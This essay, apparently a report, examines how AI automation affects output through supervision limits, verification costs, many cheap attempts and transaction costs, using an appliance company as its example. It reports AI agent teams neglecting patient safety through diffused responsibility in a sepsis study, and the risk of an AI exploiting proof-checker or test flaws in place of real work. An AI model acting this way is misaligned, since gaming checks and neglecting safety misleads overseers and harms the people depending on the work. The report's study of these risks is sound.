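Amdahl's law implies that automating the second half of a job raises output more than automating the first. Trammell's argument implies that automating the first half raises output even less than Amdahl's law suggests. The gains could grow again when automation spreads across many jobs, if machines learn from their work and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person.

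The invoice clerks at the appliance company do almost only short-horizon tasks, so AI could take over their whole job. The head of product's job mixes short and long tasks, and they may have learned a lot about ovens by answering complaints, testing prototypes and comparing suppliers, most of which AI could do. In Trammell's model, workers keep doing some of the tasks that machines could do, because the practice makes them better at the tasks that machines can't. If the head of product does the same, AI will save less time than they now spend on tasks it could do. If they hand all those tasks to AI, the company will save the time but may choose a worse oven.

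## One person directing many AI agents

If the head of product at the appliance company handed every short-horizon task to AI, they would still have to tell the agents what to do, answer their questions and decide whether to accept the results. The company's output would depend on how much AI work one person can direct. Economists use the term *span of control* for the number of workers, or AI agents, that a person can direct effectively.

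### Why one manager can't direct everyone

Some people manage better than others, yet the best manager doesn't run the whole economy. Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, built a theory of firm sizes on differences in managerial talent. Caselli (2025), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Executive Pay Caps*, gives a compact version, in which a manager with talent z and l workers produces

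output = z × F(l)

A firm's output rises with the number of workers, but each extra worker adds less than the one before because the manager's attention is limited. Managers hire until the next worker would add only as much as the wage. Talented managers get more out of every worker and so run larger firms, while people below a certain level of talent earn more as employees.

Cheap AI labor has the same effect as a fall in the wage. Suppose a manager with l workers produces F(l), the square root of l, and AI does the workers' jobs at a tenth of the cost. Each manager then uses 100 times as many workers and produces 10 times as much. If F(l) is l^0.8 instead, output rises 10,000 times. The result depends almost entirely on how fast the returns to adding workers diminish, which is an input to the model.

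In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano offered a reason for the limit. In a *knowledge hierarchy*, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a simple form of the model. A manager is fully occupied with n workers when

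n × (1 − z) × h = 1

Here z is the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and h is the time the manager needs to help with one problem, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on it. If workers spend a day on each problem and solve 80% of them alone, and helping takes a tenth of a day, one manager can direct 50 workers. Either raising the 80% to 90% or halving the time it takes to help doubles that number. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* reports that the span of control of American chief executives doubled between 1986 and 2008, and that more knowledgeable workers need less of a manager's time.

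AI workers do not always widen the span. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds that as AI automates more of the workers' job, the best span can narrow before it widens. The formula above shows one way this could happen. If AI workers finish a problem in half a day but still need help with a fifth of them, each one asks twice as many questions a day, so the manager can direct only 25. But those 25 finish the same 50 problems a day, so a narrower span doesn't necessarily reduce output.

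Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful, which makes human time the scarce input. In their model, AI about as good as today's routine workers pushes people out of routine work and into handling exceptions. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct many cheap agents, and the least knowledgeable lose. Total output is higher if AI can work on its own than if it can only give advice.

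Their equations also imply a limit on how much a supervisor can add. AI alone solves a share z of its problems, so even a supervisor who can solve everything adds only the remaining 1 − z. Across the n agents one person can supervise, that totals 1/h. If h is a tenth, the supervisor solves ten extra problems a day, whether AI alone solves 80% or 99%. With the better AI, one person can supervise 1,000 agents instead of 50, but those agents would have produced nearly all of their output without supervision.

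This cap applies to helping with problems, not to choosing which problems are worth solving. Ide and Talamàs acknowledge that their model doesn't explain where production opportunities come from.

### What happens when people control several robots

Robotics researchers have measured the span of control directly. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, defined *fan-out* as the number of robots a person can control at once:

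fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time is how long the person spends on each robot, which includes noticing that it needs attention, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. A driver has to steer a car the whole time, so one person can drive only one car at a time, a fan-out of one. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup.

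To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for prize money. Each person directed 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, while the best planned a route around anything nearby. In mazes with few obstacles, people kept an average of 1.8 of the simplest robots moving, or 9.1 of the best. The best robots ran nearly five times as long between commands, which explains the whole difference. More obstacles lowered the average for the best robots to 5.1, and a smaller screen lowered it further, to 4.0.

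Faster robots needed new commands sooner. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the average number in motion fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so the robots together covered about as much ground as before.

The formula leaves out the time that robots spend waiting. People can solve only one hard problem at a time, so other robots queue, and an operator may not notice that a robot needs help at all. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time:

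fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too low. In simulated missions with four drones, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for their operator cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of this waiting occurred because operators had lost track of what was happening. Even when the drones were so automated that operators handled only exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

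Operators' trust in the robots also matters. Olsen and Wood's volunteers often redirected robots that were doing fine, or gave them short, safe goals. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguished how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further people fell short of the number of robots they could have controlled. Both of the older formulas overestimated fan-out.

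### A day of supervising AI

Suppose the appliance company's head of engineering does nothing but direct AI. They have 480 minutes a day and spend ten minutes specifying and checking each task, and each task would take a person four hours. They get through 48 tasks, equal to 24 person-days of work. Now suppose one task in five goes wrong and takes an hour to repair. The average task then needs 22 minutes of human time, and the day's total falls to about 11 person-days. In general,

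person-days directed = L × 480 / (c + f × r)

where L is the size of a task in person-days, c is the minutes spent specifying and checking it, f is the share of tasks that need repair and r is the minutes each repair takes.

| Case | Human minutes per task | Tasks per day | Person-days directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 10 | 48 | 24 |
| One task in five needs an hour's repair | 22 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
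| As above, but tasks are eight hours long | 22 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| As above with four-hour tasks, but only one in 20 needs repair | 13 | 36.9 | 18.5 |
| One in five needs repair, but specifying and checking take five minutes | 17 | 28.2 | 14.1 |
| All three improvements together | 8 | 60 | 60 |

Repairs take more than half of the 22 minutes. Even if specifying and checking took no time, the head of engineering could direct only 20 person-days of work, fewer than if the AI's work never needed repairs.

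Longer tasks help only if they don't need proportionally more supervision. If an eight-hour task takes 20 minutes to specify and check, and each repair takes two hours, the total stays at 10.9 person-days. It would probably be lower, since errors accumulate over more steps. The calculation also assumes that the head of engineering can work at full capacity all day. If the 70% limit for drone operators applies here, the total falls to 7.6 person-days.

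The number of agents running at once is a poor measure of how much work a person directs. If AI needs an hour for each four-hour task, the fan-out formula gives 60/22, or fewer than three agents, for 11 person-days of work. If AI needs only 15 minutes, a single agent finishes before the head of engineering is ready to give it another task.

Supervision also limits the gains calculated with Amdahl's law and its extensions. If a person spends 22 minutes on a task that used to take 240, short tasks get done about 11 times faster, however fast the AI is. If long-horizon work was a fifth of the total and σ is 0.5, output then rises to 5.1 times its old level. In the table's best case, where each eight-hour task takes eight minutes of human time, output rises to 10.9 times its old level. It approaches the 25-fold ceiling only as human time per task approaches zero.

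### Is checking the last bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need to check AI's work will hold the economy back. Computing power and accumulated data keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long feedback takes. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because people can judge the output in seconds.

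They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm may profit from using this work without checking it if other people bear most of the harm when it fails. Measured output would then rise while hidden problems accumulated. They also expect skilled checkers to become scarcer as entry-level jobs disappear.

Firms don't need to check every result. Suppose a check takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, which costs $10, and 1% of the AI's results are faulty. Even if the checks catch every fault, checking every result is worthwhile only if a fault costs more than $1,000. A company should accept the occasional mistake in an internal invoice summary, but check the software that switches off an overheating oven much more carefully.

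Sampling can also replace most checks on routine work. If an inspector examines 300 randomly chosen results and finds no faults, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all results are faulty. At ten minutes each, these checks take 50 hours whether AI produced 10,000 results or ten million. But sampling doesn't find the faulty results outside the sample, and it works badly when a single rare failure could burn down a house. The company also needs a new sample whenever the model or the kind of work changes.

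People can automate many checks as well, including much of code review. Catalini and colleagues also warn that an AI checking another AI's work can share its blind spots. This is a serious problem when the check is only a model's opinion, but it matters less when the check is a physical test, such as heating the oven and measuring its temperature.

A buyer can also skip checking if the seller guarantees the result or an insurer covers the loss. Catalini and colleagues expect sellers of AI work to compete increasingly on this kind of cover. If one task in a hundred causes a $500 loss, cover costs about $5 per task plus the insurer's expenses, which may be less than an engineer would charge to check the work. But whoever provides the cover has to know how often the work fails. An insurer can learn that within weeks for bookkeeping errors, but it would wait three years for its first claims on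 decisions about which oven to make. By then the company would probably be using a different AI in a different market.

Checking is therefore unlikely to be a lasting bottleneck for most work with quick results. When quality shows late, someone can still read the oven's sales figures in a few minutes, but by then the company has committed money and years to it. Checking a long-horizon decision earlier requires experienced people to study the plan and predict how it will turn out, which is nearly the same work as making the decision. Such predictions take far longer than running a test and are often wrong.

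### How many agents people run now

Software developers have gone furthest in directing AI agents. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% said they used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily.

Few users of coding agents seem to direct many at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* tracked how many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each user had active at once over 30 days. At their peak, 84% of users ran one or two sessions, and 4.7% ran four or more. Users had several sessions active for 6.1% of their active time. Even users who peaked at four or more spent over 80% of their time with one.

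Jellyfish Research suspects that human attention is the limit but couldn't confirm it. People in the sample who never ran more than one session used the tool for a median of only 0.7 hours in the whole month. The data also leave out helper agents that a session starts by itself, so a person with one session may be directing several agents. Users who reached four or more sessions saved more code changes per hour, but they may simply have been keener programmers with more suitable work.

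Programmers' accounts also suggest that review is the constraint. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) writes that he had doubted running several agents would help, because reviewing the output of one was hard enough, but that a few weeks of trying it had begun to change his mind. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend* describes an Anthropic engineer who had a few agents working throughout an interview.

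Much more code now awaits review. Amplifying (2026) counts public pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that someone can review before accepting. Those marked as the work of Claude Code rose from 7,700 a week in September 2025 to 1.9 million a week in November 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 30 full-time reviewers at the start and about 8,000 at the end. The world has enough programmers for that, but the teams that receive the most code may not, and private code would add to the total.

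Some teams already have such queues. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports on a study by the software firm Faros AI, which found that coding assistants raised developers' output but not their companies' productivity. The gains faded when reviews piled up, tests broke easily or the release process couldn't keep pace. This fits the GitHub study described earlier, in which far more code led to only slightly more releases. None of these sources measures how many hours people spend reviewing AI's work, the most important figure for the supervision formula.

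### AI agents that supervise other agents

The obvious way for one person to direct more AI agents is to have agents supervise other agents. If a person directs ten AI managers that each direct ten AI workers, the person indirectly directs 100 workers, and a third layer raises that to 1,000.

Each layer can also distort what the person wanted. *The Headless Firm* (2026) applies a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of a hierarchy passes on only part of the control exercised by the layer above. If that part is 90%, three layers leave 73% of the original control. With AI, automatic reporting and constant monitoring might reduce this loss. *The Headless Firm* predicts that this will allow larger firms in fields where the necessary knowledge is stable, such as logistics and manufacturing.

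The best evidence on how AI teams lose track of a goal comes from *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared one AI agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the AI had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance the two targets.

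With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the teams' programs caught about 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points. Someone who knows how well one agent works therefore can't assume a team of the same agents will behave the same way.

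Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

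Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. This was true whether the programmers reviewed one another or the project manager reviewed everyone. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager first write down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer responsible for the finished system, with authority to change any part of it. Together, these changes brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, and close to it on the news task for every model but one.

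The study covers only Claude models, and it measures how teams balance safety against cost, not how much work they get done. But it suggests that AI can supervise AI if one agent is responsible for the whole result and can test it. The agent in charge of the sepsis program could run it on patient records and immediately see which patients it missed.

An AI supervisor on the oven project could similarly check that the parts fit, the controls are safe and the cost is on target. But it couldn't test whether people will still want the oven in three years. Someone would have to keep reassessing that as rivals' prices and customers' kitchens changed. If doing this well takes two working days a month for each product, one person can direct about ten products, however many agents work on each.

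## Many cheap attempts in place of foresight

Trial and error can replace judgment where attempts are cheap and someone can tell which ones worked. For example, the appliance company can sell several versions of an oven and keep the one people buy. AI that does short-horizon tasks makes many kinds of attempt much cheaper, which could raise σ between those tasks and long-horizon work.

### How much extra attempts add

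Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happens to the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)^k

If each oven design has a 2% chance of selling well, a company that tries 100 designs has an 87% chance of at least one success. A rival with much better judgment, whose designs sell well 20% of the time, needs nine attempts to do as well. The first company can make up for its poor judgment if it can try eleven designs for what the rival spends on one.

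Most designs vary in quality rather than simply succeeding or failing. If their quality follows a normal distribution, the best of k designs improves as k rises, but more and more slowly.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 2% each | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above average | Expected quality of the one chosen, if scores correlate 0.5 with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
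| 1 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 3.9 | 1.9 |

If the quality of attempts is normally distributed, the first nine extra attempts raise the expected quality of the best one by 1.5 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises it by only 0.6. Returns fall more slowly if a few attempts are vastly better than the rest. Under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, for example, 100 times as many attempts make the best one about ten times as good.

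An attempt's chance of success also varies from problem to problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had a small language model answer the same mathematics problems repeatedly. The model got at least one right answer on 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and on 98.44% with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,000 attempts, but some were so hard for it that even thousands of attempts helped little.

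### The quality of the test

The last column of the table assumes that the company chooses by an imperfect score. If score and true quality are both normally distributed with correlation r, the chosen design's true quality is on average only r times as far above the mean as its score, measured in standard deviations. With r at 0.5, choosing from 100 designs works about as well as choosing from six with a perfect test, and choosing from 1,000 works about as well as choosing from twelve with a perfect test.

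Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge advances in science and technology. They suspect that laboratory models of disease have become worse, on average, at predicting what works in patients, because once a good model has led to good treatments, researchers have less reason to keep using it and are left with the poor ones.

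Scannell, quoted in the Timmerman Report (2023), argues that raising a model's correlation with clinical success from 0.5 to 0.6 can matter more than a tenfold or sometimes a hundredfold gain in brute force. The formula above gives similar figures for large searches. To match the gain from the better model, a company that screens 1,000 compounds would have to screen about 12,000, and one that screens 10,000 would have to screen about 300,000. Stricter safety rules may also have made drugs more expensive, so the historical trend is only suggestive.

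The kind of mistake the test makes also matters, because accepting bad attempts is a much bigger problem than rejecting good ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that rejecting good attempts does little harm, since AI can keep trying until one passes. But if one attempt in 1,000 is right and the test accepts one bad attempt in 100, only about one accepted attempt in eleven is right, and making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio.

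Strong selection can even make results worse. Suppose one design in 10,000 is useless but gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A company that tries 100 designs has a 1% chance of producing one like this. If it tries 30,000, the chance is 95%, and the company would select the useless design because of its score.

Without a reliable test, the model in *Large Language Monkeys* gained much less from extra attempts. Taking the most common answer, or having another model score the answers, often failed to find the rare correct one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting settles on the model's most frequent answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make voting more likely to choose it. The paper lists a few areas with good automatic tests, such as code with a test suite and computer-checkable proofs, but most work has no comparable test.

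### Searching for programs and proofs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for solutions to problems where a computer can score the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model modifies the better ones, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. Researchers have used it to establish new limits on how well any fast algorithm can solve certain problems, including a version of the traveling salesman problem. An open-source successor, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

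The user normally has to supply AlphaEvolve's evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Designing an evaluator instead of choosing the answer themselves saves experts labor if one evaluator can score thousands of attempts, but they first have to know what a good answer looks like.

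Mathematics avoids much of this work because the statement of a theorem already defines success. Andrew Wiles took seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check each step of a proof soon after someone writes it. Proving a theorem in Lean is therefore a short-horizon task, however long it takes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians write about them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

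OpenAI's October 2026 release is the best-documented example of a wide search. The company gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, without needing to know in advance which ones it could solve, and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of those 372. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

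Binder estimates that an AI system typically needs about $110 of computing to solve an open problem and $940 to write the proof in Lean, though the first figure is based on only nine problems. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 attempts cost $110, the total was $440,000, or about $1,900 for each problem fully solved. Writing each proof in Lean would add about half that amount.

OpenAI concentrated its search on a harder question, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down even if the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company assigned some groups of AI agents to prove that they can't and others to prove that they can. When about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes from other famous problems. A group of about 10,000 found the answer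 88 hours after the effort began, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Binder puts the computing cost at $2.7 million. People still decided where to search, but they could revise that decision within days.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, depended more on expert judgment. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge guided Claude models through months of repeated work. The work produced 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, using several independent checkers.

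Even this test needs protection from intense search. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how AI helped people find bugs in proof checkers in 2026, which raised the worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen an AI try this without being asked. Programmers responded with more checkers, including some they had proved correct. People also have to confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem. They had done this for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had done it for the October results by October 10, according to Leech and colleagues.

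The mathematical results are better evidence for the value of a quick, accurate test than for the value of many attempts. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they owe more to the model's skill than to repetition. Companies have also said little about their failures, and counting only the successes makes p look far too high. When OpenAI announced ten results in August at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Epoch AI found the same lack of information about attempts on the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

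### Products that customers have to judge

Online companies can test many commercial ideas quickly. In an A/B test, a website shows a new version to some randomly chosen visitors and the old version to the rest, then compares what the two groups do. Ron Kohavi ran such tests at Microsoft. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (2017), which he wrote with Stefan Thomke, reports that about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10% to 20% of tests had positive results.

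People had thought all of these ideas worth testing, so their judgment was a poor guide even to outcomes they could measure within weeks. One Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and it waited more than six months before an engineer tested it. The change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

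Large gains like this are rare but account for most of the total. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Eduardo Azevedo and colleagues found that the best 2% of ideas at Bing produced about three quarters of all gains. They argue, according to *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), that when a few ideas are this much better than the rest, companies should test many ideas on fewer visitors each. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) objects that the analysis leaves out false discoveries and the cost of putting ideas into practice.

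AI can write thousands of versions of a web page, but the number of visitors limits how many can be tested. A site with a million visitors a week can run one test on all of them or 100 tests on 10,000 each. An effect must be about ten times as large to be detected in one of the smaller tests as in the single large one. That may be acceptable to a company looking for another $100 million headline, but not to one that needs many small improvements. Most tests also end within weeks, so a change that attracts clicks now and annoys customers later may look like a success.

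Venture capital is a slower and more expensive search. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, examined more than 21,000 startup investments from 2004 to 2013. About 65% lost money, 4% returned at least ten times the amount invested, and 0.4% returned at least fifty times. An investor who chose 50 of them at random would have an 87% chance of at least one tenfold return.

These figures suggest that even people who study startups for a living can't reliably tell which will succeed, so they invest in many. If AI makes startups cheaper to build, investors can fund more of them. But each startup still has to find customers, and investors often wait years to learn whether it has. The additional apps in the GitHub study described earlier did not increase total use in their first three months, so more attempts may also lower each one's chance of success.

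### Physical costs, waiting and decisions made once

A design that exists only on a computer may cost a few dollars to test, but a working oven needs steel, wiring and a technician. Suppose a prototype costs $50,000 and one standard deviation of quality is worth $1 million to the appliance company. Even with a perfect test, the company should stop at ten prototypes, because the tenth adds about $54,000 of expected value and an eleventh would add only about $48,000, less than the prototype costs.

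If simulation could test designs as accurately as prototypes for $10 each, the company should test about 23,000, and the best would be about four standard deviations above average instead of 1.5. Cutting the cost per attempt by a factor of 5,000 therefore improves the result by a factor of about 2.6. If the simulation's scores correlated only 0.5 with true quality, the gain would be about two standard deviations, not much more than with prototypes.

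Waiting is harder to reduce. If it takes three years to learn whether an oven sells and lasts, running 100 trials at once still takes three years. That is much faster than trying one design at a time, which would take 150 years on average to produce a success if each design had a 2% chance. But the company still has to wait three years before it can use the results of one round to design the next. AlphaEvolve can go through a great many rounds in that time. Early orders could shorten the company's rounds, but only if they predict later sales well.

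Some decisions allow no second attempt. If a company merges with its main rival and the merger goes badly, it can't go back and try a different partner. AI could simulate thousands of mergers, but if the simulations all shared a wrong assumption about how the two workforces, their customers or competitors would behave, running more of them wouldn't correct it.

An economy can try many approaches at once even when a single firm can't. If twenty appliance makers each bet on a different kind of oven, customers will probably get a good one even if most of the bets fail. Investors who own shares in all twenty are protected too. Cheaper attempts could bring in more firms, which would reduce the economy's need for foresight more than it would reduce any one manager's. But trying many approaches still takes years, and it doesn't help with decisions that all firms share, such as a national electrical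 standard.

### Which decisions can become searches

A company can turn a long-horizon decision into a search if it can make varied attempts cheaply, abandon the failures, and get an early result that predicts the eventual one. For example, a company could choose the cooking programs for an internet-connected oven this way, without anyone having to predict how people will cook in three years. AI can write hundreds of programs, and the company can send different versions to different households, see within weeks which ones people keep using, and replace the rest overnight.

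Repeated attempts are a poor substitute for foresight when the company is deciding whether to build a second plant. It can't build fifty plants and keep the best, and the first months of operation would provide little evidence of whether demand will fill the plant for twenty years. Renting a small factory first would quickly reveal problems with local suppliers and staff, but someone would still have to judge how many ovens people will buy in the 2040s.

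## Cheaper search, contracting and coordination

Renting a small factory works as an experiment only if the appliance company can find one, agree on a price and make the owner keep to the deal. Economists call the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing and enforcing agreements *transaction costs*. When these costs are high, companies make long commitments instead. For example, a company that can't easily rent factory time builds its own plant and has to guess demand twenty years ahead. If AI greatly lowered transaction costs, companies might need less long-horizon work.

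### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why anyone forms a company if markets already coordinate people well. The appliance company has employees, instead of hiring a different freelancer for every job each day, because finding new people and agreeing on their pay would cost more than having a manager assign the work. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) restates Coase's rule that a firm stops growing when organizing one more activity internally costs as much as buying it on the market.

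Coase thought an invention like the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it did more to lower the cost of managing people or the cost of buying from outsiders. The same is true of AI, which can both collect quotes from suppliers and keep track of work inside the company.

Oliver Williamson later put more weight on the danger that partners will exploit each other. Suppose a supplier spends $2 million on a machine that makes heating elements only for this company's ovens. Once the machine is running, the company can demand a lower price, because the supplier has no other customer for the elements. A supplier who expects this will charge more from the start or refuse to buy the machine. A contract could prevent the problem only if it covered everything that might happen over the machine's life, which nobody can foresee. Williamson therefore expected companies to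 make such parts themselves.

### How much of the economy consists of transacting

*Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986) was the first attempt to add up these costs. It separates the cost of making something from the cost of exchanging it. When a family buys a house, the carpenter's wages are a production cost, while the lawyer's fee and the agent's commission are transaction costs. Delivering a couch counts as production, because the maker would have to move it even to use it at home.

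They counted all the resources used in finance, insurance, real estate, and wholesale and retail trade. In other private firms, they counted the wages of people whose main job was buying, selling, coordinating or monitoring, such as managers, foremen, clerks and accountants. By this measure, transacting rose from 26% of American output in 1870 to 55% in 1970. With a more cautious treatment of government, it rose from 24% to 47%.

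If AI halved the cost of that 55%, the same people and machines could produce about 38% more of everything else. If AI removed the cost entirely, they could produce 2.2 times as much. These are one-time gains in the level of output, and even the larger one, spread over ten years, would mean growth of only about 8% a year. For growth to reach 30% a year, the whole saving would have to come within three years.

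The 55% is a rough guide to what AI could save. It leaves out unpaid time, such as the weekends a family spends looking at houses. It includes physical work in shops and the work of police officers, whom Wallis and North weren't sure they should count. It also includes nearly all managers, so it overlaps with the earlier estimates of what management is worth.

Another reason for caution is that transacting took a growing share of output in the same century that railways and telephones made it easier to deal with distant partners. Wallis and North explain that people increasingly bought from strangers, which required more searching, more detailed contracts and more enforcement. Big factories also needed more staff to secure supplies and sell what they made. AI could likewise lead people to make many more transactions instead of spending less on them. That could still be worth a lot, because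 coordination costs limit how far people specialize, and cheaper exchange could bring gains that the 2.2 figure leaves out.

### Which steps give quick feedback

Suppose the appliance company wants a three-year contract for heating elements. Much of the work is reading, comparing and writing, and a person can check the results within days. But each step also involves a judgment that nobody can check until much later.

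| Step | What AI could do within days | What the company learns only later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a supplier | Search every catalog and request hundreds of quotes | Whether the supplier stays in business |
| Comparing offers | Line up prices, specifications and test results | Whether the elements last ten years |
| Bargaining | Negotiate with every supplier at once | Whether a hard bargain soured the relationship |
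| Writing terms | Draft a contract and look for gaps | Whether it covers the dispute that arises in year three |
| Monitoring | Check each delivery and invoice | Whether the supplier cut corners that tests don't detect |
| Settling disputes | Collect the evidence and propose a settlement | Whether the two companies still want to work together |

AI could handle the whole purchase of a box of standard screws, because the last column hardly matters there. In a contract that ties two companies together for years, that column contains most of the risk.

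### The case for a "Coasean singularity"

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that AI will transform markets. They point out that transaction costs are often the cost of human labor, and that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance very cheaply. They expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but don't predict the direction of most of these shifts.

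People would use agents in place of brokers and recruiters, and also for tasks that were never worth the trouble, such as collecting thirty quotes for fixing a sink. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt agents first where they already pay for help or use large platforms, as in housing and job search. Selling a house should be easier to delegate than buying one, because a seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things and may not be able to list them.

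Agents would also bargain differently from people, who settle partly because they get tired of haggling. An agent needs only computing power to haggle, so it could negotiate with many landlords at once and start more than a year before a summer rental.

The boldest prediction is that AI agents could make it possible to run markets that demand too much of people. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described a way to match two groups, such as workers and employers. Each worker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and this continues until every worker has a place or has run out of choices. In the final matching, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. The method requires everyone to rank their options, and a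 person couldn't realistically rank thousands of jobs, but an agent that knew what its user wanted could do so in minutes.

Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that these changes would make everyone better off. Many economists expected the internet to push sellers toward a single low price, but it largely didn't. Sellers could respond to shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. A platform might also supply its own agents and have them steer buyers toward whatever earns it the most. The chapter is theoretical, so evidence for its claims has to come from experiments with working agents.

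### When agents trade with each other

Early experiments found flaws in how AI agents shop and negotiate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues in which AI shopping agents had systematic biases and their choices depended strongly on the model used. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes another 2025 study, by Zhu and colleagues, in which AI buyers and sellers negotiated over consumer goods. Some models did much better than others, and some deals involved overspending or made no sense.

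If better agents win better prices, companies will pay for better agents. But when both sides upgrade, the price may end up where it started, and neither side will have produced more. Hard bargaining can also put deals at risk. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) notes that in markets such as freight, counterparties can drop an agreed deal for a better one, so an agent also has to be a partner that others will choose.

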